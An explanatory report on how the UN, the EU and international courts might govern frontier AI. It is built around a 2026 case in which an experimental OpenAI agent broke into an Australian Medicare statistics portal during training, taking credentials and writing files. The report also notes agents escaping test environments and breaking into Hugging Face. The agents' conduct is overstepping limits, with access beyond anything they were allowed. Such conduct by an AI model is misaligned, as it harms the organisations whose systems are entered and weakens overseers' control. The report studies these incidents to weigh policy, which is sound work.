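# The United Nations, the European Union and International Courts as Models for Governing Advanced AI

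## What a global regime for AI would have to govern

Global governance of artificial intelligence is the effort to put AI systems under rules that apply in more than one country. Most of it concerns frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop these models, and people use them almost everywhere. No global body licenses the developers, inspects their computers or fines them.

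In international relations, a regime is the set of rules and institutions that govern one subject, such as the treaty and UN agency that govern civil aviation. People who want a regime for AI usually start from existing institutions, especially the United Nations, the European Union and the international courts. Others doubt that AI needs a global institution and would rely on national laws and agreements among the few states where the developers and computers are located.

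### How an AI system comes to lie in several countries

An AI system is transnational when its development, computers, users and effects are spread over several countries. For example, a company in the United States might train a model, run it in a data centre in Norway and sell access to a customer in Brazil, who uses it to defraud a pensioner in Kenya. The United States can order the company to change the model, Norway can inspect the data centre, and Brazil can arrest the customer. Kenya has the strongest reason to act because the victim is there, but its police have no power to act in the other three countries.

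A model is harder to govern once its developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can alter the model, withdraw it and keep records of what the model does. After publication, anyone with enough computing power can copy the model, run it in another country and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies even if ordered to.

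AI agents add a further difficulty because they can act directly on computers in a country where nobody has bought the product or even heard of it. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task in many steps, without a person approving each one. Governments have long controlled foreign goods through market-access conditions, rules that a product or company must meet before it enters a market. These conditions give governments little control over a model that its developer never put on sale.

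### The Medicare portal case

That last possibility became real in Australia in 2026. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a website where researchers look up aggregate figures. In June, OpenAI, the US company that makes ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) that one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI wanted the answer from published statistics.

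The best chronology of the breach is in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Canberra time (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it ran commands on the server through the public reporting interface without an account or password. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote its own files to the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records, and Australian officials quoted in A News's *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) said the portal is separate from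 the systems that handle individual claims.

Nobody in Canberra or at OpenAI noticed the Medicare incident at the time. After a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and code, in July, OpenAI began reviewing its billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had written up the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI took another four weeks to tell Australia. During that time, in early September, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was in California to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and talk about collaboration.

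The notice arrived by email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, at an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day and found the message the following afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the vulnerability nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly.

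About twelve weeks passed between the intrusion and the first notice, and OpenAI itself did not know about the intrusion for roughly the first eight. It spent the remaining four "validating and investigating the facts", according to its explanation, which ITPro reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI still got the facts wrong. According to the email, it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Australia depended on the developer to learn that the breach had happened and, at first, what it involved.

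The same statement covered three other Australian bodies. Marles had described the agents' contact with them as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But by OpenAI's account, its agents had found an exposed access key in Victoria and used it to query a health reporting system. OpenAI could not say how much of the material in it was meant to be open.

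Albanese set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. He complained to Altman about the delay. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary committee in Sydney, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared on 6 October and said, "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*).

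Kwon's mundane explanation was that OpenAI's staff had seen a technical problem and written to their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his promise that OpenAI would now notify first and investigate afterwards, and his statement that it was monitoring training runs in real time. He offered some evidence that this worked, since the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion the week before, within 48 hours.

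In November the Australian government accepted every recommendation of its rapid review. Albanese announced compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions), and a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival US developer, had both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report and acknowledged that notification was voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

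OpenAI will probably face no penalty for what happened in June. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, the police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also states without qualification that the agent broke no current law. This is a second-hand report, and it goes further than Marles, who said in September only that the incident raised the question of whether the agent had broken the law. No prosecutor has brought that question to court.

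The damage was small, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The case is useful here because Australia had not agreed to the test, had no right to information about it, and had no inspector who could have examined it.

### Jurisdiction, consent and compliance

Jurisdiction is the legal power of a state, institution or court over a person, company, place or dispute. It rests primarily on territory. The portal belonged to an Australian agency, so Australia had a good claim to apply its law to the intrusion. But while a state may pass rules about conduct abroad, it may not send its police, auditors or bailiffs into another country without permission, and an Australian parliamentary summons has no force in California.

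Countries can still exercise jurisdiction over foreign AI developers. Canadian privacy regulators examined the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models behind ChatGPT and found that OpenAI's initial collection of personal information for training was overbroad, as Digital Watch reported in *OpenAI found non-compliant in Canadian ChatGPT privacy probe*. The weight of such findings depends a good deal on what the company has, or wants, in the country. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The project gives OpenAI a reason to stay on good terms with the Australian government, but it would not have that reason in a country where it had no plans.

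International law starts from consent, so a treaty or a court binds a state only if that state has agreed to it. If 150 countries ratify a treaty on AI, the others have no obligations under it, and most treaties let members leave. Customary international law also binds states that never signed anything. It develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. One customary duty is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from harming other states. No international court has decided whether this duty covers a private company's training runs, but it would matter a great deal for AI if it did.

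Consent also explains why treaties are slow to affect companies. A treaty normally binds the governments that join it, and each government must then pass a law that binds its companies. If a developer's home government does not join, or joins but never passes the law, the developer has no new duty.

Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the reason for it, while enforcement is action that penalises a rule-breaker or stops the breach. States and companies comply with many rules that nobody enforces, because the rule suits them, because they want others to keep it too, or because a bad reputation would lose them money. OpenAI's 48-hour warning to New South Wales matched a reporting rule that Australia had not yet written, but it came after a public scandal and was a small burden on the company. Compliance with undemanding rules is weak evidence that a developer would comply as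 well when a rule meant delaying a profitable model.

### Four powers, and who holds them

A governing institution may make rules, check whether others follow them, judge disputes about them, and punish breaches. Few international bodies have all four powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material but has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council. The International Court of Justice gives binding judgments but cannot enforce them itself.

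Verification is checking by someone other than the regulated party, and it matters when a company's account of itself is in doubt. In the Medicare case there was none. OpenAI searched its own records, decided what they meant and chose when to write. Before the incident, Australia had left AI risks to its existing regulators, with the AI Safety Institute to test models and advise, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that "we have no federal oversight of AI models". There was also hardly any rule to check against. OpenAI conceded, in a statement carried in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, that the industry had no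 clear standard for reporting misalignment.

Australia's planned regulator would make up for much of this within Australia. It would still need the cooperation of OpenAI or the US government to inspect a training run in the United States, and that dependence is the best argument for considering international governance.

The United Nations mainly binds states. Its General Assembly can adopt resolutions on AI, but these are recommendations. A treaty negotiated there binds the states that ratify it, and the Security Council can in some circumstances give orders to all 193 members. The US government would ordinarily be responsible for applying a UN rule to OpenAI.

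The European Union binds both states and companies. Its 27 members have given it power to make laws in agreed fields. These laws are supranational, meaning that they are made above the state and apply without a new agreement each time. Many also have direct effect, so people and companies can rely on them in national courts. A state consents once, on joining, and can withdraw its consent only by leaving, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. EU law can also bind foreign companies that do business in the EU, as the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, does.

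International courts bind those who have accepted their jurisdiction, and sometimes people whose own state has not. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, hears cases between states that have agreed to its jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights lets individuals sue any of the 46 states that have joined its convention. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for a short list of crimes such as genocide, and it can try a citizen of a non-member state for a crime committed in a member's territory. None of the three hears cases against companies.

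### Where the positions part

Supporters of the three models and those who prefer national rules and small agreements disagree most about power. The leading developers are in states that can withstand a great deal of outside pressure, and it is unclear what any institution could do if the United States or China refused to obey it. A related dispute is whether an international rule can bind a developer and its AI system directly, or has to be applied through a government that may have reasons to protect its own industry.

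A regime would also have to detect violations. The one organisation that held the Medicare records did not discover the breach for weeks, so a rule against such breaches would be worth little unless someone could find them quickly. Finally, it matters how many countries join. A few states host most of the frontier developers and might settle the main rules among themselves, unless a developer can move, or published weights can be copied, to a country that never joined.

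## The case for building on the United Nations

In the Medicare case, Australia had to deal with the effects of a test that a foreign company ran under foreign law. Supporters of a UN regime think this could happen to any country, so the UN should write the rules because nearly all countries belong to it. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world has a seat. He added that 111 of the countries at the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion of AI.

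Ho, Barnhart and colleagues made a more detailed argument in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and another, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. They argued that national regulation may fail even inside the country that passes it, because people there can use foreign AI products and be harmed by accidents abroad. States also gain from being ahead in AI, so each has a reason to regulate lightly. If an international body can check that everyone is keeping to an agreement, a government can restrain its own companies with less fear that rivals will take advantage.

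Poorer countries have a further reason to want a common institution, since few of them could test a frontier model themselves or respond quickly to an attack. In HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

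These arguments support some international institution, but Ho and colleagues left open whether it should be new or grow out of an existing one. Part of the case for the UN in particular is that nobody could replace it. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible" and said of the organisation, "We would never be able to build this again" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Supporters also point to precedents. Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that states had agreed rules and built institutions for dangerous technologies before, citing nuclear arms control and aviation safety (UN News, 2025).

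### The Call for Control and the Bridgetown summit

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, put the case to other governments on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the names of 22 leaders and ministers, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Call makes three demands:

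1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for a joint response.

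The third demand is the most ambitious, although the signatories committed only to exploring it. By November, 32 states and the Commission supported the Call. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was an original signatory. Albanese was one of the original signatories, and his office had learned of the weakness in the Medicare portal only two days before the Call appeared.

Guterres went further on 23 November at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. He asked member states to develop, within the next year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. The framework would have six parts: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, minimum transparency,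 independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for every country in carrying out the other five. Guterres also proposed a global fund for building AI expertise, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026).

Guterres made a more modest request when he spoke to reporters at the close, calling on states "to begin discussions" on the framework, dpa-AFX reported. Gill had already explained that countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or a regulation. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. Guterres will also be out of office for nearly all of the year he asked for.

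The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, wanted more than guidance. An interviewer asked her whether a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should be able to switch off the developer's models in an emergency. She said yes to both. She said small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them. Barbados could write these requirements into its own law, but it would struggle to enforce them against a company in California. The UN appeals to such a country because it could, in principle, oblige the US government to act.

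### What the Security Council can order

The power to give such an order comes from the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. The Security Council has 15 members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council must take several steps before it can bind anyone.

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has used the term broadly. In 2014 it applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which no state or army had caused. An AI system that helped terrorists make a pathogen, or that its developer could no longer control, would fit the term at least as well.

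Once it has made that finding, the Council can impose measures short of force under Article 41, such as partly or completely cutting economic relations or communications with a country. It could tell all members to stop selling advanced chips to a particular buyer, or to disconnect a data centre from their networks. Article 42 covers military action. All UN members have agreed under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, including those they opposed or had no vote on. A government cannot object that AI safety is a domestic affair, because the Charter's protection of domestic affairs does not apply to these enforcement measures. It also cannot rely on a conflicting trade agreement, because Charter obligations take priority over those in other treaties.

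Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision on substance needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto any binding Council measure on AI, even one that concerns their own companies. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but it can still vote on enforcement.

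The Security Council veto does not apply to procedural votes, so nine members can put a subject on the agenda even if permanent members object. The veto can also protect a rule the Council has adopted, because repealing a resolution with no expiry date takes another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. A future US president could not end a binding AI resolution by withdrawing from it, as past presidents have done with treaties.

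The Security Council has not worked out how its powers apply to AI. *Aware but Unwired*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the meaning of Article 39 for AI among the gaps in the Council's practice. It notes that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that can be traced to them, whereas AI incidents involve private companies and systems that outsiders can hardly observe. The paper argues that the Council has most of the tools it needs but lacks the political will to adapt them.

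### Resolutions 1373 and 1540

Most Security Council orders deal with one conflict or one country, but occasionally the Council has told every state to pass laws restricting private actors. In 2014, for example, resolution 2178 required all states to make it a serious crime to travel abroad to take part in terrorism, or to pay for or organise such travel. The earlier resolutions 1373 and 1540 are broader and are the best precedents for a binding UN rule on AI.

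The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It required all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze the assets of people who commit or support terrorist acts, and deny them safe haven. An earlier treaty against terrorist financing contained similar duties, but few states had ratified it. The resolution made much of the treaty's content binding on all states immediately. The Council also set up a committee of all 15 of its members and gave states 90 days to report to the committee on what they had done.

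The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, after the exposure of a network led by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had sold nuclear technology to several countries. The resolution requires states to adopt and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure and account for the materials, police their borders and control exports. They report to a committee, which can ask questions and arrange help but cannot fine a state that does nothing. Nearly every state has reported at least once, though the quality of national laws still varies widely.

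A resolution on AI could follow the same pattern. None exists, but after a finding that the misuse or loss of control of frontier models threatens international peace, its main paragraphs might require every state to:

- make it a crime to use AI to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons;
- require developers in its territory to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, to protect the weights from theft, and to monitor agents during training as well as after release;
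- require developers to report a serious incident within a fixed number of hours, and pass the report on to any country the incident affected;
- report to a Council committee on its laws and how it applies them.

The first of these would be a small step, since resolution 1540 already covers biological weapons made by non-state actors, whatever tools they use. The others would be much larger steps. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned, which fits smugglers much better than licensed software companies. An AI resolution would have to name developers explicitly and regulate a business that is legal and, in several countries, a source of national pride.

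The politics would be different too. Both resolutions passed unanimously, largely because no permanent member wanted to protect terrorists or nuclear smugglers, but the United States and China want their AI companies to succeed. Even in 2004, some states outside the Council, including India, objected that 15 governments should not legislate for the rest. An AI resolution would face the same objection more strongly because it would affect a whole industry. The two precedents establish that the Council can legally do this, but they are little evidence that the permanent members would agree to it for AI, except perhaps for a rule as narrow as a ban on AI-assisted weapons.

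### The aviation model

The UN system also makes rules through specialised agencies, where the veto plays no part. These organisations have their own treaties, members and budgets, and work with the UN under formal agreements. AI scholars usually borrow from the example of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which 193 states belong to under the Chicago Convention of 1944. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, found that scholars also frequently discuss the nuclear inspectorate, and that several would combine its features with those of ICAO, the UN's climate science panel and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

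ICAO's 36-state council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's member states reject it. A country that departs from a standard must tell ICAO, so that other countries know. Each government writes the standards into its own law and uses that law to license its airlines, pilots and aircraft.

Since 1999 ICAO has audited governments to check whether they have the laws, trained inspectors and licensing systems they need to supervise their own airlines. ICAO publishes the results but does not certify airlines itself.

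The pressure to meet ICAO's minimum standards comes from other states. A scheduled airline needs permission to fly into another country, and under the convention a government has to recognise foreign licences and airworthiness certificates only if they meet those standards. ICAO publishes its findings, and each government decides which carriers to refuse. Ho and colleagues compare this to a ban on flights from places without "ICAO-certification", which is slightly inaccurate because ICAO does not certify countries.

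Thailand shows how a UN agency's audits can lead a government to improve safety. Early in 2015, auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found serious weaknesses in Thailand's aviation oversight. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in June ICAO published a formal safety concern. The Thai government replaced its regulator and began recertifying its airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017. Thailand acted because its airlines and tourist industry were losing money, so no court case or threat of force was needed.

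The model appeals to people who work on AI because aviation, like AI, has a few manufacturers whose products are used worldwide. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on ICAO and its counterpart for shipping, the International Maritime Organization, and includes incident investigation among the functions worth copying. The main weakness, as Ho and colleagues acknowledged, is that international standard-setting is slow. An AI model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available. They suggested that smaller groups of states might have to deal with urgent risks first.

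### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how an aviation-style system could govern AI. States would found an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI. The organization would certify jurisdictions whose laws and regulators met those standards, and national regulators would oversee companies and individual projects.

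Under the proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, certified countries would then ban imports of all goods whose supply chains use AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. The ban could cover a car if its manufacturer had designed the brakes with a model from such a jurisdiction. Certified countries could also stop exporting specialised AI chips to uncertified ones. A country that stayed outside would lose customers and computing power, which would give its companies a reason to lobby for joining.

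Under this design, the international body would be smaller than a global licensing agency, because national regulators do the daily work, and it would need less access to companies' secrets. The design could also cover models that ordinary market-access rules don't cover because they are never sold, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal. If certification depended on how a country supervises training and testing, the United States could lose its certification over a model that never left the laboratory, which would affect every AI product from the country.

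That penalty would be so severe that it is hard to believe countries would impose it. Thailand's neighbours could turn away Thai flights with little harm to themselves. A country that refused every product containing American AI would lose software that its hospitals, banks and ministries use, and would probably risk retaliation as well. The model works best against a country that needs the others more than they need it. It might well stop a developer from moving to a small state with no rules. Nearly all the other large economies would have to act together for it to work against the two countries where the leading developers are now.

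Detection is harder too. An airliner has to file a flight plan and land at an airport, where inspectors can examine it. An AI agent that arrives over the internet doesn't pass through customs. Customs officers can't look at a car and tell which AI model helped design it, so they would depend on the manufacturer's paperwork.

### What the UN has built so far

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and confirmed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does, and leaves policy to governments. Its first report appeared shortly before the July dialogue. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) quotes the warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The panel also told policymakers that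 by the time they had the evidence needed to govern AI, it might be too late to act. In September it published a brief on the risks of misaligned agents, which described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart of the panel. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Governments, companies and researchers exchange views there but do not vote on rules. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), said that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the present political climate.

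In March 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. A Chinese state-backed academy is leading work to turn the standard into a shared testing system. Such standards are voluntary, but companies may follow them because buyers and lenders ask for them, and they could later supply the technical content of a binding rule. This process roughly matches the first stage of the aviation model, but it doesn't include audits or allow countries to refuse access to those that fail to comply.

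The Security Council has discussed AI since July 2023, when Britain held the presidency (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). Its meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). France, which held the Council's monthly presidency, called the meeting. It argued that AI spreads knowledge with military uses in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which would bring the subject within the Council's remit (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). This argument is roughly the first half of a finding under Article 39.

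Bengio told the Council that agents had done things that would be crimes if a person had done them. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for warning governments of new vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reported that he also asked for common global tests for misuse and loss of control.

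The chief executives of two leading developers asked for much of what the Call for Control demands. The Security Council's permanent members disagreed much more. France wanted common rules within the UN, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, while the United States opposed any global regulator. In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 尚 and 谭 (2026) report that Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide on its own controls and any dialogue should proceed by consensus between governments. The meeting ended without an agreement, and at least one permanent member would probably veto a binding resolution at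 present.

Nothing the UN has built for AI can compel anyone. The panel has no right to see a developer's records, the Dialogue cannot adopt rules, and the ITU's standards are optional. The framework Guterres proposed would not change this. The Security Council can compel states, but on AI it has so far only held briefings and debates.

The New York University researchers still see some legal value in the debates, because a principle that states keep endorsing there, such as meaningful human control over AI in war, may eventually become customary law. This takes years, however, and a state that objects openly and consistently while a custom is forming can usually avoid being bound by it.

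### What the UN could have done in the Medicare case

When Albanese revealed the breach to reporters in New York, the Council was meeting nearby to discuss AI systems that escape their developers' control. Australia was not a member of the Council, but under the Charter any UN member may bring a situation to the Council's attention. The Council could have held another meeting, but it could hardly have called the copying of some files from a statistics website a threat to international peace, and the United States could have vetoed any order against OpenAI. The General Assembly could have passed a resolution recommending that developers report such incidents, and the scientific panel could have written about the case using whatever OpenAI and Australia chose to publish.

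A resolution modelled on Security Council Resolution 1540 would have changed more, provided it had been in force and the United States had carried it out. If OpenAI had been legally required to report within 48 hours of its security team's write-up, Australia would have heard in mid-August instead of on 10 September, and Marles would have known about the breach before he met Altman.

An agency like ICAO could have given Australia a right to investigate. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry. The countries of the airline and the manufacturer may send representatives, and any state with relevant information must hand it over on request. If the same rules had applied to AI incidents, Australia would have led the investigation of its own portal and could have asked the US government for OpenAI's logs, instead of having to accept an email that was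 wrong about the credentials.

A reporting duty or an inquiry begins only after someone notices an incident, and for about eight weeks nobody had noticed this one. The audit is the part of the UN model that could have shortened that delay. International auditors could have asked whether the United States requires developers to monitor their training runs in real time, as OpenAI says it now does, and published the answer. But the US government would still have had to let them in and act on what they found.

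## The case for the European Union's way of making law

Auditors from a UN agency could examine OpenAI's training runs only if the US government let them in. The European Union depends less on the US government because its executive, the European Commission, can demand documents directly from a company in California and fine it for refusing. The company has a reason to cooperate because it wants to keep selling to the EU's population of about 450 million.

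The Commission already treats large US companies this way. In July 2026 it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the biggest online platforms, and President Trump threatened to retaliate against the EU, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (AP, 2026) reports that the EU can likewise fine developers that break the AI Act or shut them out of its market, and that the rules cover Chinese developers such as DeepSeek as well as American ones.

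Some campaigners therefore want governments to use existing law before they seek a treaty. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, replied to the Call for Control that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before. cash.ch reported his view that the EU and the US government could hold developers to account today by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer attacks. He thought the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end the recklessness. The AI Act contains no prison sentences, so that part of his plan depends on national prosecutors.

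Researchers and campaign groups, including the French non-profit SaferAI, made a similar request in a letter to the Commission's leaders shortly before its powers over AI developers took effect in August 2026. They argued that the regime would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

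Enforcing existing law does not rule out a treaty. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, signed the Call for Control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter of November 2026 that asked EU leaders both to enforce the AI Act fully and to back an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed.

A global regime could copy the way the EU binds companies that want to sell there. Much more ambitiously, it could try to copy the way the EU binds its member states.

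### How EU law binds governments

Most EU laws need the approval of the European Parliament, which voters elect, and of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member governments vote. The Council usually decides by qualified majority. For a Commission proposal, that means at least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. No state has a veto in these votes, and a state that is outvoted still has to obey the law. Taxation, foreign policy and a few other subjects still require unanimity.

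A government that loses a vote does not always comply. In 2015 the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against a plan to move asylum seekers out of Italy and Greece, but the Council adopted it. Hungary and Slovakia asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to annul the plan. They lost, but Hungary still took in nobody under it.

The EU can usually count on national judges to apply its law because of two judgments from the 1960s. In the first case, Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, had imported a chemical from West Germany and objected when customs charged it a duty of 8% instead of 3%. The founding treaty forbade member states to raise such duties, but the Dutch government argued that a company could not rely on a treaty between states. The Court of Justice held in *Van Gend en Loos* (1963) that a company could do so in an ordinary Dutch court as long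 as the treaty rule was clear and unconditional, a principle known as direct effect.

The other case began when Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, refused to pay an electricity bill of less than 2,000 lire in protest at Italy's nationalisation of the power industry. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Court held that a national law cannot override the treaty, even if parliament passed the law later. Under this principle, which lawyers call primacy, a judge in any member state must set aside a national law that conflicts with a directly effective EU rule.

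Courts in the EU's 27 member states might interpret the same rule differently. Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union therefore lets any national court ask the Court of Justice what an EU rule means, and generally requires courts of last resort to ask. The Court of Justice interprets the rule, and the national court then decides the case. A government that wants to ignore that interpretation has to defy its own courts as well as the EU, which is politically harder than ignoring a UN resolution.

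Ordinary people can use this system against AI companies too. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Individuals can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

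When a member state breaks EU law, Article 258 of the treaty lets the Commission send a formal letter, then an opinion with a deadline, and finally sue the state in the Court of Justice. If the state loses and still does not comply, the Commission can go back to the Court under Article 260 and ask for a lump-sum fine, a recurring one or both.

### The daily fines on Poland

The Court can also fine a state before a case is over. A 2019 Polish law strengthened a system for disciplining judges, including those who questioned whether the government had properly appointed their colleagues. The Commission sued Poland under Article 258. In July 2021 the Court's vice-president ordered Poland to suspend the main parts of the law until the Court ruled. Poland did not comply, and on 27 October the vice-president imposed a fine of €1 million a day.

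The fine was €1 million a day from 3 November 2021 to 20 April 2023, which came to €534 million over 534 days. In July 2022 Poland replaced the disciplinary chamber of its supreme court with a new body, and the Court later halved the daily fine because Poland had partly complied. The lower rate applied for 45 days, until the day before the final judgment of 5 June 2023, and added €22.5 million, bringing the total to €556.5 million.

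Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money in instalments from EU funds it owed to Poland, which it could do without Poland's consent. The Polish government challenged some of the deductions, and the EU's General Court, which hears such cases first, rejected the challenge in February 2025.

The fine was less successful at changing Polish policy. It came to less than 0.1% of Poland's annual output, and the government kept most of the disciplinary system until it lost power after the October 2023 election. The Commission was also withholding far larger sums over the rule of law. It unblocked up to €137 billion in February 2024, after a new government promised to restore the courts' independence. Polish voters had many reasons to change their government, so it is hard to say how much the money mattered.

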